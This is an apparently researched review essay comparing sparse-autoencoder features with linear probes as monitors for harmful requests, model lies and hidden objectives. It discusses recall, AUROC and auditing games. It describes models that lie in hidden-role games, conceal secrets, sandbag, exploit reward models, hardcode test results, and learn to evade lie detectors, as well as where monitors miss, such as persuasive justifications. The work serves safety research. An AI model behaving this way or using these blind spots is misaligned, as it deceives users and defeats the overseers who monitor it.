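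Two further differences probably matter, though neither team tested their effects separately. DeepMind limited its classifiers to at most 50 features, while Anthropic's could use as many as the training penalty allowed. Anthropic's raw-activity classifier also reached only 0.90 on the translated prompts, which left room for improvement, whereas no method could have improved much on DeepMind's 0.999.

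*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, helps to separate these causes. Tillman and Mossing tested detectors of harassment and violence, among other things, on GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models. Their dictionary had 512,000 features, and they trained it further on conversations but not on text chosen for these tasks. With max-pooling, classifiers worked best when they used about 1,000 features, and they outperformed linear probes on raw activations. This suggests that a dictionary doesn't always need training text on the topic it will be used to monitor.

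This dictionary kept only the 64 highest-scoring features on each token. Before running the detectors, Tillman and Mossing replaced that rule with a fixed threshold. They also tried pooling the scores from before selection, which worked equally well. Losing a feature on one token apparently does little damage when the detector pools 1,000 features over a whole prompt.

Tillman and Mossing's best method was "prompted probing", which doesn't use a dictionary. The model reads the passage together with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and a linear probe classifies the passage from the model's activity just before it would answer. This needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well. But the model has to process the passage again, so they recommend SAE classifiers when there isn't enough computing power for that.

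Each of these studies covers only a few tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE classifiers with other methods on a wide range of datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the alternatives, and describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before.

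In Smith and colleagues' summary of these results, SAE classifiers rarely won. Their advantage was clearest when many training labels were wrong, and they did best on simple datasets for which the dictionary had one highly relevant feature. Max-pooled features sometimes beat probes that read a single token, but they did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. This suggests that some of the advantage Anthropic and OpenAI reported came from looking at the whole prompt, which a classifier can do without a dictionary.

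I would not conclude that the studies contradict each other. A large, max-pooled group of features can be a good detector, sometimes better than a simple linear probe, but none of the results shows that one feature or a handful is good enough.

### What AUROC leaves out

All the figures from DeepMind and Anthropic given so far are AUROCs, and an operator cannot tell from an AUROC how many harmful requests a monitor would miss. For example, a hypothetical detector might score 94% of harmful prompts above every harmless prompt and the other 6% below every harmless prompt. A second might score 6% of harmless prompts above every harmful prompt and the rest below every harmful prompt. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.94, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first has a recall of about 94% and the second has a recall of zero.

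A high enough AUROC does guarantee some recall. Let $r$ be the recall at a false-positive rate $f$. Recall can only rise as the false-positive rate rises, so the ROC curve is no higher than $r$ to the left of $f$, and it is never higher than 1 to the right. The area under it is therefore at most $fr+(1-f)$, which gives

$$1-r\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{f}$$

DeepMind's linear probe has an AUROC of 0.999, which means it misses at most 10% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate in the earlier example of a million conversations, the upper bound on the miss rate is 100%, so the AUROC doesn't guarantee any recall. The probe on the original reconstruction has an AUROC of about 0.95, which doesn't guarantee any recall at false-positive rates below about 5%. Its true recall may be much better than this worst case, but the AUROC alone isn't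 enough to determine it.

Real detectors do fall into this gap. ShieldGemma, with its AUROC of 0.94 and recall of only 0.30 at a false-positive rate of 1%, did worst in Llorente-Saguer's tests against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where recall ranged from about 15% to 30%. His own probes show the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are averages over 12 small models for three ways of fitting a direction:

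| Method | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction trained to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference between the average harmful and average harmless prompt | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle from a trained direction | 0.962 | 0.607 |

The last method misses nearly twice as many harmful prompts as the first. The recalls differ by 0.19 but the AUROCs by only 0.02, so the methods look interchangeable on AUROC alone.

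### Monitors at the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals

A language model that refuses a harmful request has in effect detected it, so an operator may ask how much a monitor adds. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 monitors with the models' own refusals on 15 open models. The monitors read raw activations, not SAE features. For each model, the team set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted how many harmful prompts the monitor caught.

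The test prompts reworded existing requests. Some harmful ones used slang, misspellings, jailbreaks or a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained alarming words. At a typical false-positive rate of 4.5%, the models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. The same monitor detected 23% when it read the activity at the end of the user's instruction, and 44% when it read the activity just before the reply. These figures are medians over the models. Within a typical model, the monitor's detection rate just before the reply was about 7 percentage points higher than the model's refusal rate, a smaller gain than the medians suggest.

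Even the gain over the model's own refusals is hard to interpret. Just before the reply, the model's internal activity largely reflects whether it is about to refuse, and every monitor that clearly outperformed the refusals closely tracked that decision. The team also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. When they audited 135 replies that this search had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Part of the gain therefore came from detecting refusals that the search had missed.

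A monitor that follows the model's decision about whether to refuse will tend to miss the harmful requests the model is willing to answer, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch. Those misses are also correlated, because the models refused 65% of harmful requests with superficial changes in wording but only 5% of those with a persuasive justification. A user who learned to add a justification would usually get past the model, and often past the monitor too.

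These results also affect how to interpret DeepMind's 0.999. Linear probes in this study had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in training. On the reworded prompts, a probe that read the end of the instruction and was trained on 2,000 examples of each class had an AUROC of 0.81 and caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, about the same as refusal. "Out of distribution" can mean many things, and DeepMind's probe had been trained on several jailbreaks. The DeepMind study is good evidence that linear probes beat small groups of features on that test, but weaker evidence that linear probes are reliable monitors.

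The threshold also depends on the harmless prompts in the test. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only harmless prompts with alarming words, the same probe caught far more harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for refusal. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore informative only if the harmless test prompts resemble the monitor's real traffic.

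Nobody seems to have run this comparison on SAE features. A dictionary reconstructs the same activations, so its features could easily have the same weakness, and they would also miss any information the dictionary loses in reconstruction.

### Recall as an entry requirement

Some researchers use recall when they choose safety features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a public database of 1,758 labelled features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. The features come from dictionaries for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers started from 10,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair contains a concept, and a language model wrote the other to be as similar as possible without it. They labelled only features above a minimum recall and a minimum precision on these pairs.

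This procedure is better than starting from top examples because it counts texts on which a feature did not activate. But the main comparison of dictionaries in *Safe-SAIL* lists how many safety features each dictionary yielded and how well their labels predict their activations, without giving recall for the features that passed. The second measure, like other label scores, tests the label.

The measure closest to recall in that comparison is the number of features that, in more than a quarter of pairs, fired on the text with the concept but not on the matched text without it. The best dictionary had 406 such features. This threshold is low for a safety monitor, since a feature that barely exceeds it could fail to fire on nearly three quarters of the texts with the concept. It may be sensible for mapping what a model represents, which was Weng and colleagues' aim.

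Precision on such pairs can also be misleading, because half of the texts contain the concept. A feature that fires on 30% of texts with the concept and 1% of their twins has a precision of 97% on the pairs, but ShieldGemma, with the same two rates, had a precision of about 0.3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The feature's precision in use would probably be higher than 0.3%, because ordinary prompts are less confusing than the twins, but we can't tell from the pairs how much higher.

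*Safe-SAIL* shows that the dictionary that best reconstructs a model's activity can be useless for finding safety features. As the number of active features per token rose from 200 to 2,000, the reconstruction became almost perfect, but the number of safety features fell from 1,160 to none.

### Is one labelled feature a fair test?

A defender of SAEs can reply that, because of splitting and absorption, the fair test for detecting harmful intent uses a trained group of features rather than a single one. This is a good reply to the claim that the dictionary contains nothing useful because its best single feature fails. The results from Anthropic and OpenAI show that a dictionary can contain a great deal of useful information.

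Training a classifier on a group of features removes much of the reason for using features, however. The engineer needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and features were attractive partly because they seemed to make such datasets unnecessary. With the same examples, the engineer could train a linear probe, which needs no dictionary. The features' labels also matter much less, since training decides which features to use and how much weight each gets. A weighted sum of 1,000 features is hard to read as an explanation of why an alarm went off. The Anthropic team also tried short decision trees over features, which people could read, but these performed worse.

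Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a different objection in an exchange with the DeepMind team. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with no features missing, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use.

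Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that he would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second. A large gap suggested to him that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. He said the team's change of direction was also based on other evidence, including low sensitivity.

Marks is right that the experiment can't settle what a perfect dictionary would do. For someone choosing a monitor today, Nanda's point carries more weight, because the available dictionaries are imperfect and the reason for a miss doesn't make it less harmful. (The same comparison has also gone against SAEs in work on deception.)

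Marks's proposal does fit what features have done best in these studies, which is help people find mistakes. In their classifier for biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on instructions about academic formatting and counted as evidence of harmlessness. They appended each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier built on features and the one built on raw activity both passed almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, so their recall fell close to zero. Phrases that the team found by inspecting individual neurons had far less effect. The feature did not have to be a good detector of anything dangerous to help the team find this weakness.

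## Experiments on detecting lies and strategic deception

Lies are harder to identify than most harmful requests, which anyone can recognise by reading them. The same false sentence may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, therefore defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie for the model that made it. To count the lies that a feature misses, researchers need cases in which they know what information the model had when it answered. Games with secret roles are one source of such cases, because the prompt tells the model its role.

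### Silent features in a game of hidden roles

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted the party game Secret Hitler for language models. The model gets the rules and an invented record of the game so far, in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader. It wins at once if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round they nominate it, and two of them ask it to say outright whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. Under the rules, players must not lie in speeches, but nobody enforces this and the new president can pardon lying. The model then writes its speech, and it is lying if it claims to be a Liberal.

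All 38 models in the study lied in the game at least once. This is a poor guide to how often they would lie elsewhere, since the team ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and the prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. But testing a detector mainly requires a supply of clear lies, which the game provides.

The researchers then checked some of these lies against features from Gemma Scope, which they found by searching the automatic labels in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". A feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. Four others ("deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts") did not activate on most of the lies. The same four did not activate on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment,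 in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager.

The paper gives no activation rates, so "most" could mean 60% of the lies or nearly all of them. An appendix lists "deception and betrayal" and the political feature among those "consistently flagged", but this may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them. The lies are also similar to one another because they come from the same moment in a few versions of one script, so together they may provide little more evidence about recall than a single case would.

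The fact that the secrecy feature fired does not necessarily make it a better detector. Secrecy is a theme throughout the game, including its title, and DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often the feature fires when the model is a Liberal and truthfully says so. If it fires just as often in those games, its recall equals its false-positive rate, and an alarm is no evidence of a lie. The team could check this by changing only the role assigned in the prompt.

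The features' inactivity may also be correct, because the user set up the game, assigned the role and asked the model to win, so the model's bluff doesn't deceive the user. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help an operator much. A sales agent instructed to close the deal by any means is in nearly the same position as the Fascist Leader, except that it deals with real customers.

*The Secret Agenda* gives some evidence that features with deception in their labels can stay inactive while a model tells a plain lie, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

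### Steering as a test of something else

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering. They used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire, and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They turned more than 100 features up or down. The model still lied when they fully suppressed the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and when they suppressed each of the other features that a search for deception returned. The same controls worked on an ordinary topic, where suppressing a feature for bananas kept the model from mentioning them.

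There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up the feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

These results concern whether the features control lying, and they provide little evidence about recall. Suppressing the features would fail if they missed the lie, because suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. It would also fail if the features fired on every lie but didn't cause any of them.

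*Among Us* (2025) describes experiments with the game of that name, in which hidden impostors try to avoid suspicion. Two SAE features detected deception well in the game, but the researchers could not use them to steer the model away from lying. Their success at detection is the best evidence that one or two features can work as a lie detector, at least within a single game. Linear probes trained on text in which the model pretended to be dishonest also did well, consistently reaching AUROCs above 0.95 on unfamiliar data.

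### Trades and refusals

*The Secret Agenda* contrasts the silent features with a second experiment, in which features appeared to work when taken together. The team combined passages from the earlier stock-trading study into 149 prompts that tempt the model to trade on inside information. They sorted Llama 70B's responses into "engagement" (it made the trade), "helpful" (it found the trade but did not make it) and "refusal" (everything else). Most responses were refusals. They then compared feature activity across the groups, using one dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for the 70-billion-parameter version.

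To compare them, they used t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which responses with similar activity lie close together. On the maps for both dictionaries, engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters. The team also ranked features by the difference between their average activity in the two groups:

$$\left|\,\text{mean}_{\text{engagement}}-\text{mean}_{\text{refusal}}\,\right|$$

The paper says this separates deceptive from compliant responses, but the groups differ in whether the model traded, and neither group is defined by a lie. In the original study, the trader lied later, when it reported to its manager. The top features have labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reader would expect such labels if the features responded to the text of a buy order, which a refusal lacks. A program that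 searched each response for an order might also have separated the groups.

The analysis also has no held-out test, and the paper reports neither recall nor a false-positive rate. A t-SNE map can look well separated without giving a threshold. The term "unlabelled" is slightly misleading, since it means that the features had no descriptions, but ranking them still required labelled responses. The experiment supports the modest claim that a dictionary can represent a difference in behaviour through features that nobody would find by searching for "deception".

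### A detector built from 1,598 features

Cundy and Gleave (2025) report a larger experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using DolusChat, a dataset they built of 65,000 conversations. In each, a user asks an assistant about an awkward fact contained in its instructions, and the dataset provides a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one says that everything has been normal. Because the instructions contain the fact, it is clear which reply is false.

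For Llama-3.1-8B, Cundy and Gleave collected the 1,598 features in a public dictionary whose labels matched a long list of keywords. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on these features' highest, lowest and average activations over the reply, and another on the model's raw activity at the last token of the reply. The classifier built on features had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the one built on raw activity.

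Raw activity was still much better than features with 300 labelled examples instead of 3,250. The researchers had thought features might have an advantage when labelled examples are scarce, since the keyword search had already picked out relevant features.

This result counts more against labels than against dictionaries. Cundy and Gleave gave the classifier only features whose labels matched a list of keywords, so it couldn't use helpful features with unrelated labels. The keywords included "Evidence", "Valid", "Twist" and "Juggle" as well as "Deceit". Many were only stems, such as "Decept", so the search presumably matched parts of words, and "lying" would then also have matched "underlying". The nearly 1,600 features selected this way, even when weighted by training, left out much of the information in the raw activity.

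Despite its AUROC of 0.993, the raw-activity detector caught only about half of the lies, or slightly more, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Catching more than 99% required a false-positive rate above 10%. In the example of a million conversations with 100 deceptive ones, this change would raise the number of catches from about 50 to 99 and the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 100,000, or about 2,000 more false alarms for each extra catch. Cundy and Gleave report only the AUROC for the SAE detector, but they note that the raw-activity detector can reach a high recall at a lower false-positive rate.

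The paper is mainly about what happens when developers use such a detector while training a model. The models mostly became honest when the detector had high recall, but with low recall, one of the two training methods produced models that usually lied and evaded the detector.

### Four other kinds of lie

Cundy and Gleave trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of conversation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* examines what happens when the lies change. It takes 1,000 examples from DolusChat, trains several types of classifier on Gemma-2-27B and tests them on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench. Each classifier comes in two versions, one for the model's raw activity at a layer two thirds of the way through and one for a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features at the same layer. These are the results for logistic regression:

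| The lie | AUROC, raw activity | AUROC, features | Recall, raw activity | Recall, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, a secret from its training | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
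| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Features did about as well as raw activity or slightly worse. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes the two harm-related sets as an exception, where features helped in some cases. The clearest case is a classifier that also considers pairs of inputs. On denials of hazardous knowledge, its recall rose from 0.20 with raw activity to 0.36 with features, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so the recall probably rose because the classifier raised the alarm more often overall. Where features improved AUROC on these two sets, the gains were only about 0.01, and the study did no significance tests. On average, features had no advantage under harm pressure.

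The near-tie also means less than it seems to, because both versions were close to useless on three of the four sets. (An AUROC of 0.5 is what random scores would give.) Even the recall of 0.93 on the first set is less impressive than it looks. Beyond a false-positive rate of $f$, the ROC curve never falls below the recall $r$ reached there, so the area under it is at least $r(1-f)$. Rearranging gives

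$$f\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{AUROC}}{r}$$

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.67 and a recall of 0.93 must wrongly flag at least about 28% of honest replies of this type. *Beyond Liars' Bench* used a default threshold and left false-positive rates to future work.

The study also trained a classifier on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, using the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether its last response had been deceptive. With dictionary features, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 on the four sets, almost the same as with raw activity. A classifier that used the same follow-up question but was trained on other data did little better than chance, so the question can't explain the improvement. The dictionary therefore kept most of the raw activity's information about these lies, but training on one kind of lie did not teach the classifier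 to detect another.

### Detectors that point the wrong way

On denials of hazardous knowledge, the classifiers did worse than chance. In a second model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, five types of classifier on raw activity had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, meaning that they gave the honest answer a higher score for lying than the false denial in about 81 to 88% of pairs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that the model represents a false denial made under safety pressure in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

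The wording might be a simpler explanation. In DolusChat, the truth is usually bad news, and Cundy and Gleave found that truthful replies often contain words such as "unfortunately". They wrote a lie full of such words, and their detector gave it only a 7% probability of being false. The detector also gave a probability of almost zero to "Honestly, I'm not sure", in a case where the assistant did know. Someone who falsely denies knowing how to make a weapon writes sentences like that one, while the honest answer is a confident yes. A detector that had learned to associate regret and uncertainty with honesty would therefore rate the denial as honest and the confident yes as a lie. Nobody has tested this explanation, but according to the study, the gap between the detector's training and test data probably contributes.

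In either case, an operator who had tested the detector only on DolusChat would have no warning. Pooling the four kinds of lie could also hide the problem, as it would with short and long attacks. Using the table's figures for features, a test set with equal numbers of each kind gives an overall recall of 0.35, while a set with 90% of the first kind and the rest divided equally gives 0.79.

### From text about lying to a model's own lie

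A label such as "deception and betrayal" usually comes from texts that describe deception, but a lie itself seldom mentions deception. "I am a Liberal" is an ordinary sentence that is false only because of the roles assigned earlier. A feature can activate on every story about betrayal without activating on that sentence. This would explain why a feature for "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during a false political speech.

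Detecting a lie that a model reads also differs from detecting one that it tells. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran Gemma's features on the stock trader's transcripts, but GPT-4 had told the lies in them. Similarly, other language models wrote the DolusChat replies that Llama processed. A detector with good results on such text may have learned to detect when a reply contradicts its context, which is useful but not the same as detecting that the model has decided to mislead someone.

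Lies that a model tells because the prompt asks for them may differ from lies it has been trained to tell. *Did you lie* compares the two, using 13 models trained to lie whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector that used the model's internal activity or word probabilities did much worse when the lying was trained. The models that operators should worry about most are probably more like the ones trained to lie.

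Some deception contains no false statement. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that the impostors mostly equivocated and rarely lied outright. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that the lies in a contest for lie detectors were often factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. A research agent that underweights inconvenient evidence would be hard to catch with a detector validated on such claims.

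Training on more kinds of lie has not reliably produced better detectors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained classifiers of raw activity on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, both separately and together. The best type of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer, and training on all three together was never best. The differences may partly be noise, but they don't support the idea that training on a mixture produces a general lie detector.

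Choosing directions by what they mean looks more promising. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on lies told in role-play. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a trader denied its earlier insider trading, 0.706 on the trader's first report to its manager, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a task. They then took the 100 directions along which Llama's activations varied most and gave another language model the examples at the two extremes of each. That model described each direction and rated how useful it was likely to be for detecting deception in other settings. They kept the 19 directions that received the highest score in both of two runs. Limiting the probe to these raised its AUROC on the trader's first report from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging it reached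 only 0.662, while a probe trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869.

These directions came from a standard statistical method, not an SAE, so the experiment doesn't show that SAE features would do as well. But it is close to the test Sam Marks proposed, in which people decide which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of them. Unlike Cundy and Gleave's keyword search, the experiment had the language model score directions on whether they would still be useful in a new setting, and this difference may matter. The model gave low scores to directions that seemed to track only wording.

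### What a decisive test would contain

The main obstacle is a lack of suitable examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as either deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show strategic deception, because the model may be confused or repeating a habitual phrase.

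*Rift* (2026) shows how part of a good test could work. Its experiment uses only facts that a model knew and lied about when given a reason to (24 of 35 for one small model and 11 of 35 for another). It pairs each lie with a truthful answer about the same fact, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic. A measure of the model's raw activity separated every lie from its paired truthful answer, even when the prompt told the model to make the lie sound natural. But the truthful answers came from a different prompt, which asked the model to help a teammate, and the measure may have responded to that difference. A fairer comparison would use truthful answers given when the model had the same reason to lie, and some of the excluded facts may have produced such answers.

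The test would need several kinds of deception, including omissions, false reports of finished work, deliberate underperformance and lies that came from training, and would report recall for each. The honest cases matter as much and should include honest answers from a player or trader with a motive to lie, conversations about deception in which nobody deceives anyone, and ordinary traffic. By the rule of three, showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest cases with no false alarms. Cundy and Gleave set their detector's threshold on about 300 examples, and even no false alarms on that many would show only that the rate was below about 1%.

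The researchers should also decide beforehand which tokens to read. In a model trained to deceive, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* found the difference its title describes when it analysed only the assistant's replies, but not when it analysed the whole conversation. That study is small, and features whose average activity differs between two groups may still miss many individual cases. But the choice of tokens could affect any of the experiments above. In a game whose rules discuss lying at length, reading the prompt as well as the replies could produce false alarms in every honest round.

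The test should compare four detectors on the same tokens at the same false-positive rate: a single feature chosen by its label, a group chosen by label, a group chosen with labelled examples, and a linear probe trained on those examples. If the single feature had high recall on every kind of lie, an operator could reasonably trust labels when building a monitor. If only the group chosen with examples did well, the dictionary would contain the information but its labels would be a poor way to find it. Tests so far suggest this is true for some kinds of lie. If only the probe did well, the dictionary would probably have lost something the model represents. If all four failed on a kind of lie, the model might have no common direction for deception, in which case a better dictionary would not help.

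## Auditing exercises, where one true hit may be enough

A feature that misses most cases can still give an auditor a useful clue, because one lead that holds up is enough to expose a hidden tendency. The auditor can also look at whichever features are most active, instead of relying on a few picked beforehand.

Some failures that ruin a monitor do little harm in an audit. When absorption makes a phishing feature fire in place of a deception feature, an auditor who reads the list of active features sees "phishing", which is a better lead than "deception". Splitting a concept into ten narrow features also does little harm, because the auditor needs only one recognisable feature to fire somewhere. That can happen even if every feature in the dictionary has low recall.

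In an auditing exercise, precision matters more than recall because false leads use up time. If an auditor can follow up ten leads and half of all leads are real, the chance that all ten are false is about 0.1%. If only one lead in 20 is real, that chance is about 60%.

### A model that exploited its reward model

Auditing exercises test this argument. Researchers train a tendency into a model, and people or AI agents who don't know what it is try to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one such exercise for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers train language models using reward models, which score answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic errors, and the model in this exercise had learned to give the kinds of answers they overrate and to conceal that it was doing so.

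Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging for auditing in general, but it is little evidence about any feature's recall. A team can succeed with the first lead that holds up, whichever method produced it, and has no reason to go back and count the features that should have fired but didn't. The exercise also involved only one model and one objective.

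Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Simple black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to uncover its objective. The team identified a related feature in a dictionary for the original Llama model, but they had planted the objective themselves and knew what to look for. Picking the same feature out of a long list is harder without that knowledge.

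### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again with a different tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor in AuditBench. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions, for a total of 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and half from conversations that demonstrate it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods.

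The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and can use one additional tool. At the end it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. This scoring suits the argument for precise features, since wrong guesses aren't penalised if one is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by having a second language model write varied text openings, outside the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model.

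The SAE tool runs the model on 50 generic prompts and takes the 50 most active features at each token. It discards features that mainly concern syntax, as well as whole tokens whose features have no common theme. The agent then reads the labels of the remaining features. The process can therefore fail at several points, only some of which involve recall.

One model had a hidden behaviour of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No tool that reads internal activity helped the agent find it, probably because generic prompts don't bring the behaviour out. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. For this model, the tool that lists dictionary features returned one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was a relevant clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and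 code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that the lists contain many features, and the agent has to work out which ones matter without knowing what it is looking for.

The best example of a useful hit comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. This version had learned the behaviour from documents. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 16:

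| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracles (a language model describes the activity in words) | 14 |
| Varied prompts with the start of the reply already written | 15 |
| Varied text openings | 15 |

The dictionary produced features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. This fits the argument for precise features. A gain from 1 to 8 would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons, but the researchers could choose their example from 56 models, and they had tuned the SAE tool's filter on 12 models that included this one. The result is still believable because the labels led the agent to the right question, but three other tools did better.

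The models had been trained not to confess to black-box questions, but they hadn't been trained to hide from tools that read their activity, so those tools should have had an advantage. A reader commenting on *AuditBench* was surprised that they mostly didn't outperform the black-box tools, and considered this a meaningful negative result for interpretability in auditing. Another replied that it counts mainly against current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. Both are probably right, but auditors have to work with current methods.

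### Secrets that show up during a denial

Giving an auditor a single transcript makes it easier to see what features contribute. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to keep secrets. One gives hints about a word without saying it. Another obeys an instruction written in base64 but won't reveal the instruction. The third tailors its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret, with or without information from inside the secret-keeping model.

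The researchers didn't search for features labelled "secret" or "deception". They ranked each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f)=\bar{a}_f\cdot\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it fires on text in general. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active here and rarely active elsewhere. The auditor sees either the labels of the top features or the words closest to their directions.

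On ordinary questions, this information improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the model before its secret training generally didn't help, so the useful features reflected the secret and not just the prompt. The base64 model was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some base64. Single words helped more than feature labels, which were broader.

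An auditor may not need a lie detector when the gender model denies knowing the user's gender. Classifiers trained on dictionary features caught only 11% of such denials in the experiments on lies described earlier. But a feature related to women can be active during the denial, and that is enough to reveal the secret even if no feature labelled "lying" is active.

When the auditor demanded the secret directly, features helped with the gender and base64 models but hardly at all with the hidden word. A black-box method worked better. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, which revealed the gender or the instruction more than 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is present in its activity in only a fraction of the replies. Even a perfect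 feature would not fire in the rest. Auditors who rely on features should therefore ask questions that require the model to use what it is hiding.

### When a hit is hard to confirm

Confirming a lead is straightforward if the auditor can ask about AI policy. Confirming sandbagging is much harder, because a model that performs poorly may just be weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic researchers. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The earlier Anthropic game had no such decoys.

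A blue team spent 160 person-hours on five models without knowing which were harmless, and judged one correctly. It wrongly cleared Cedar and suspected all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

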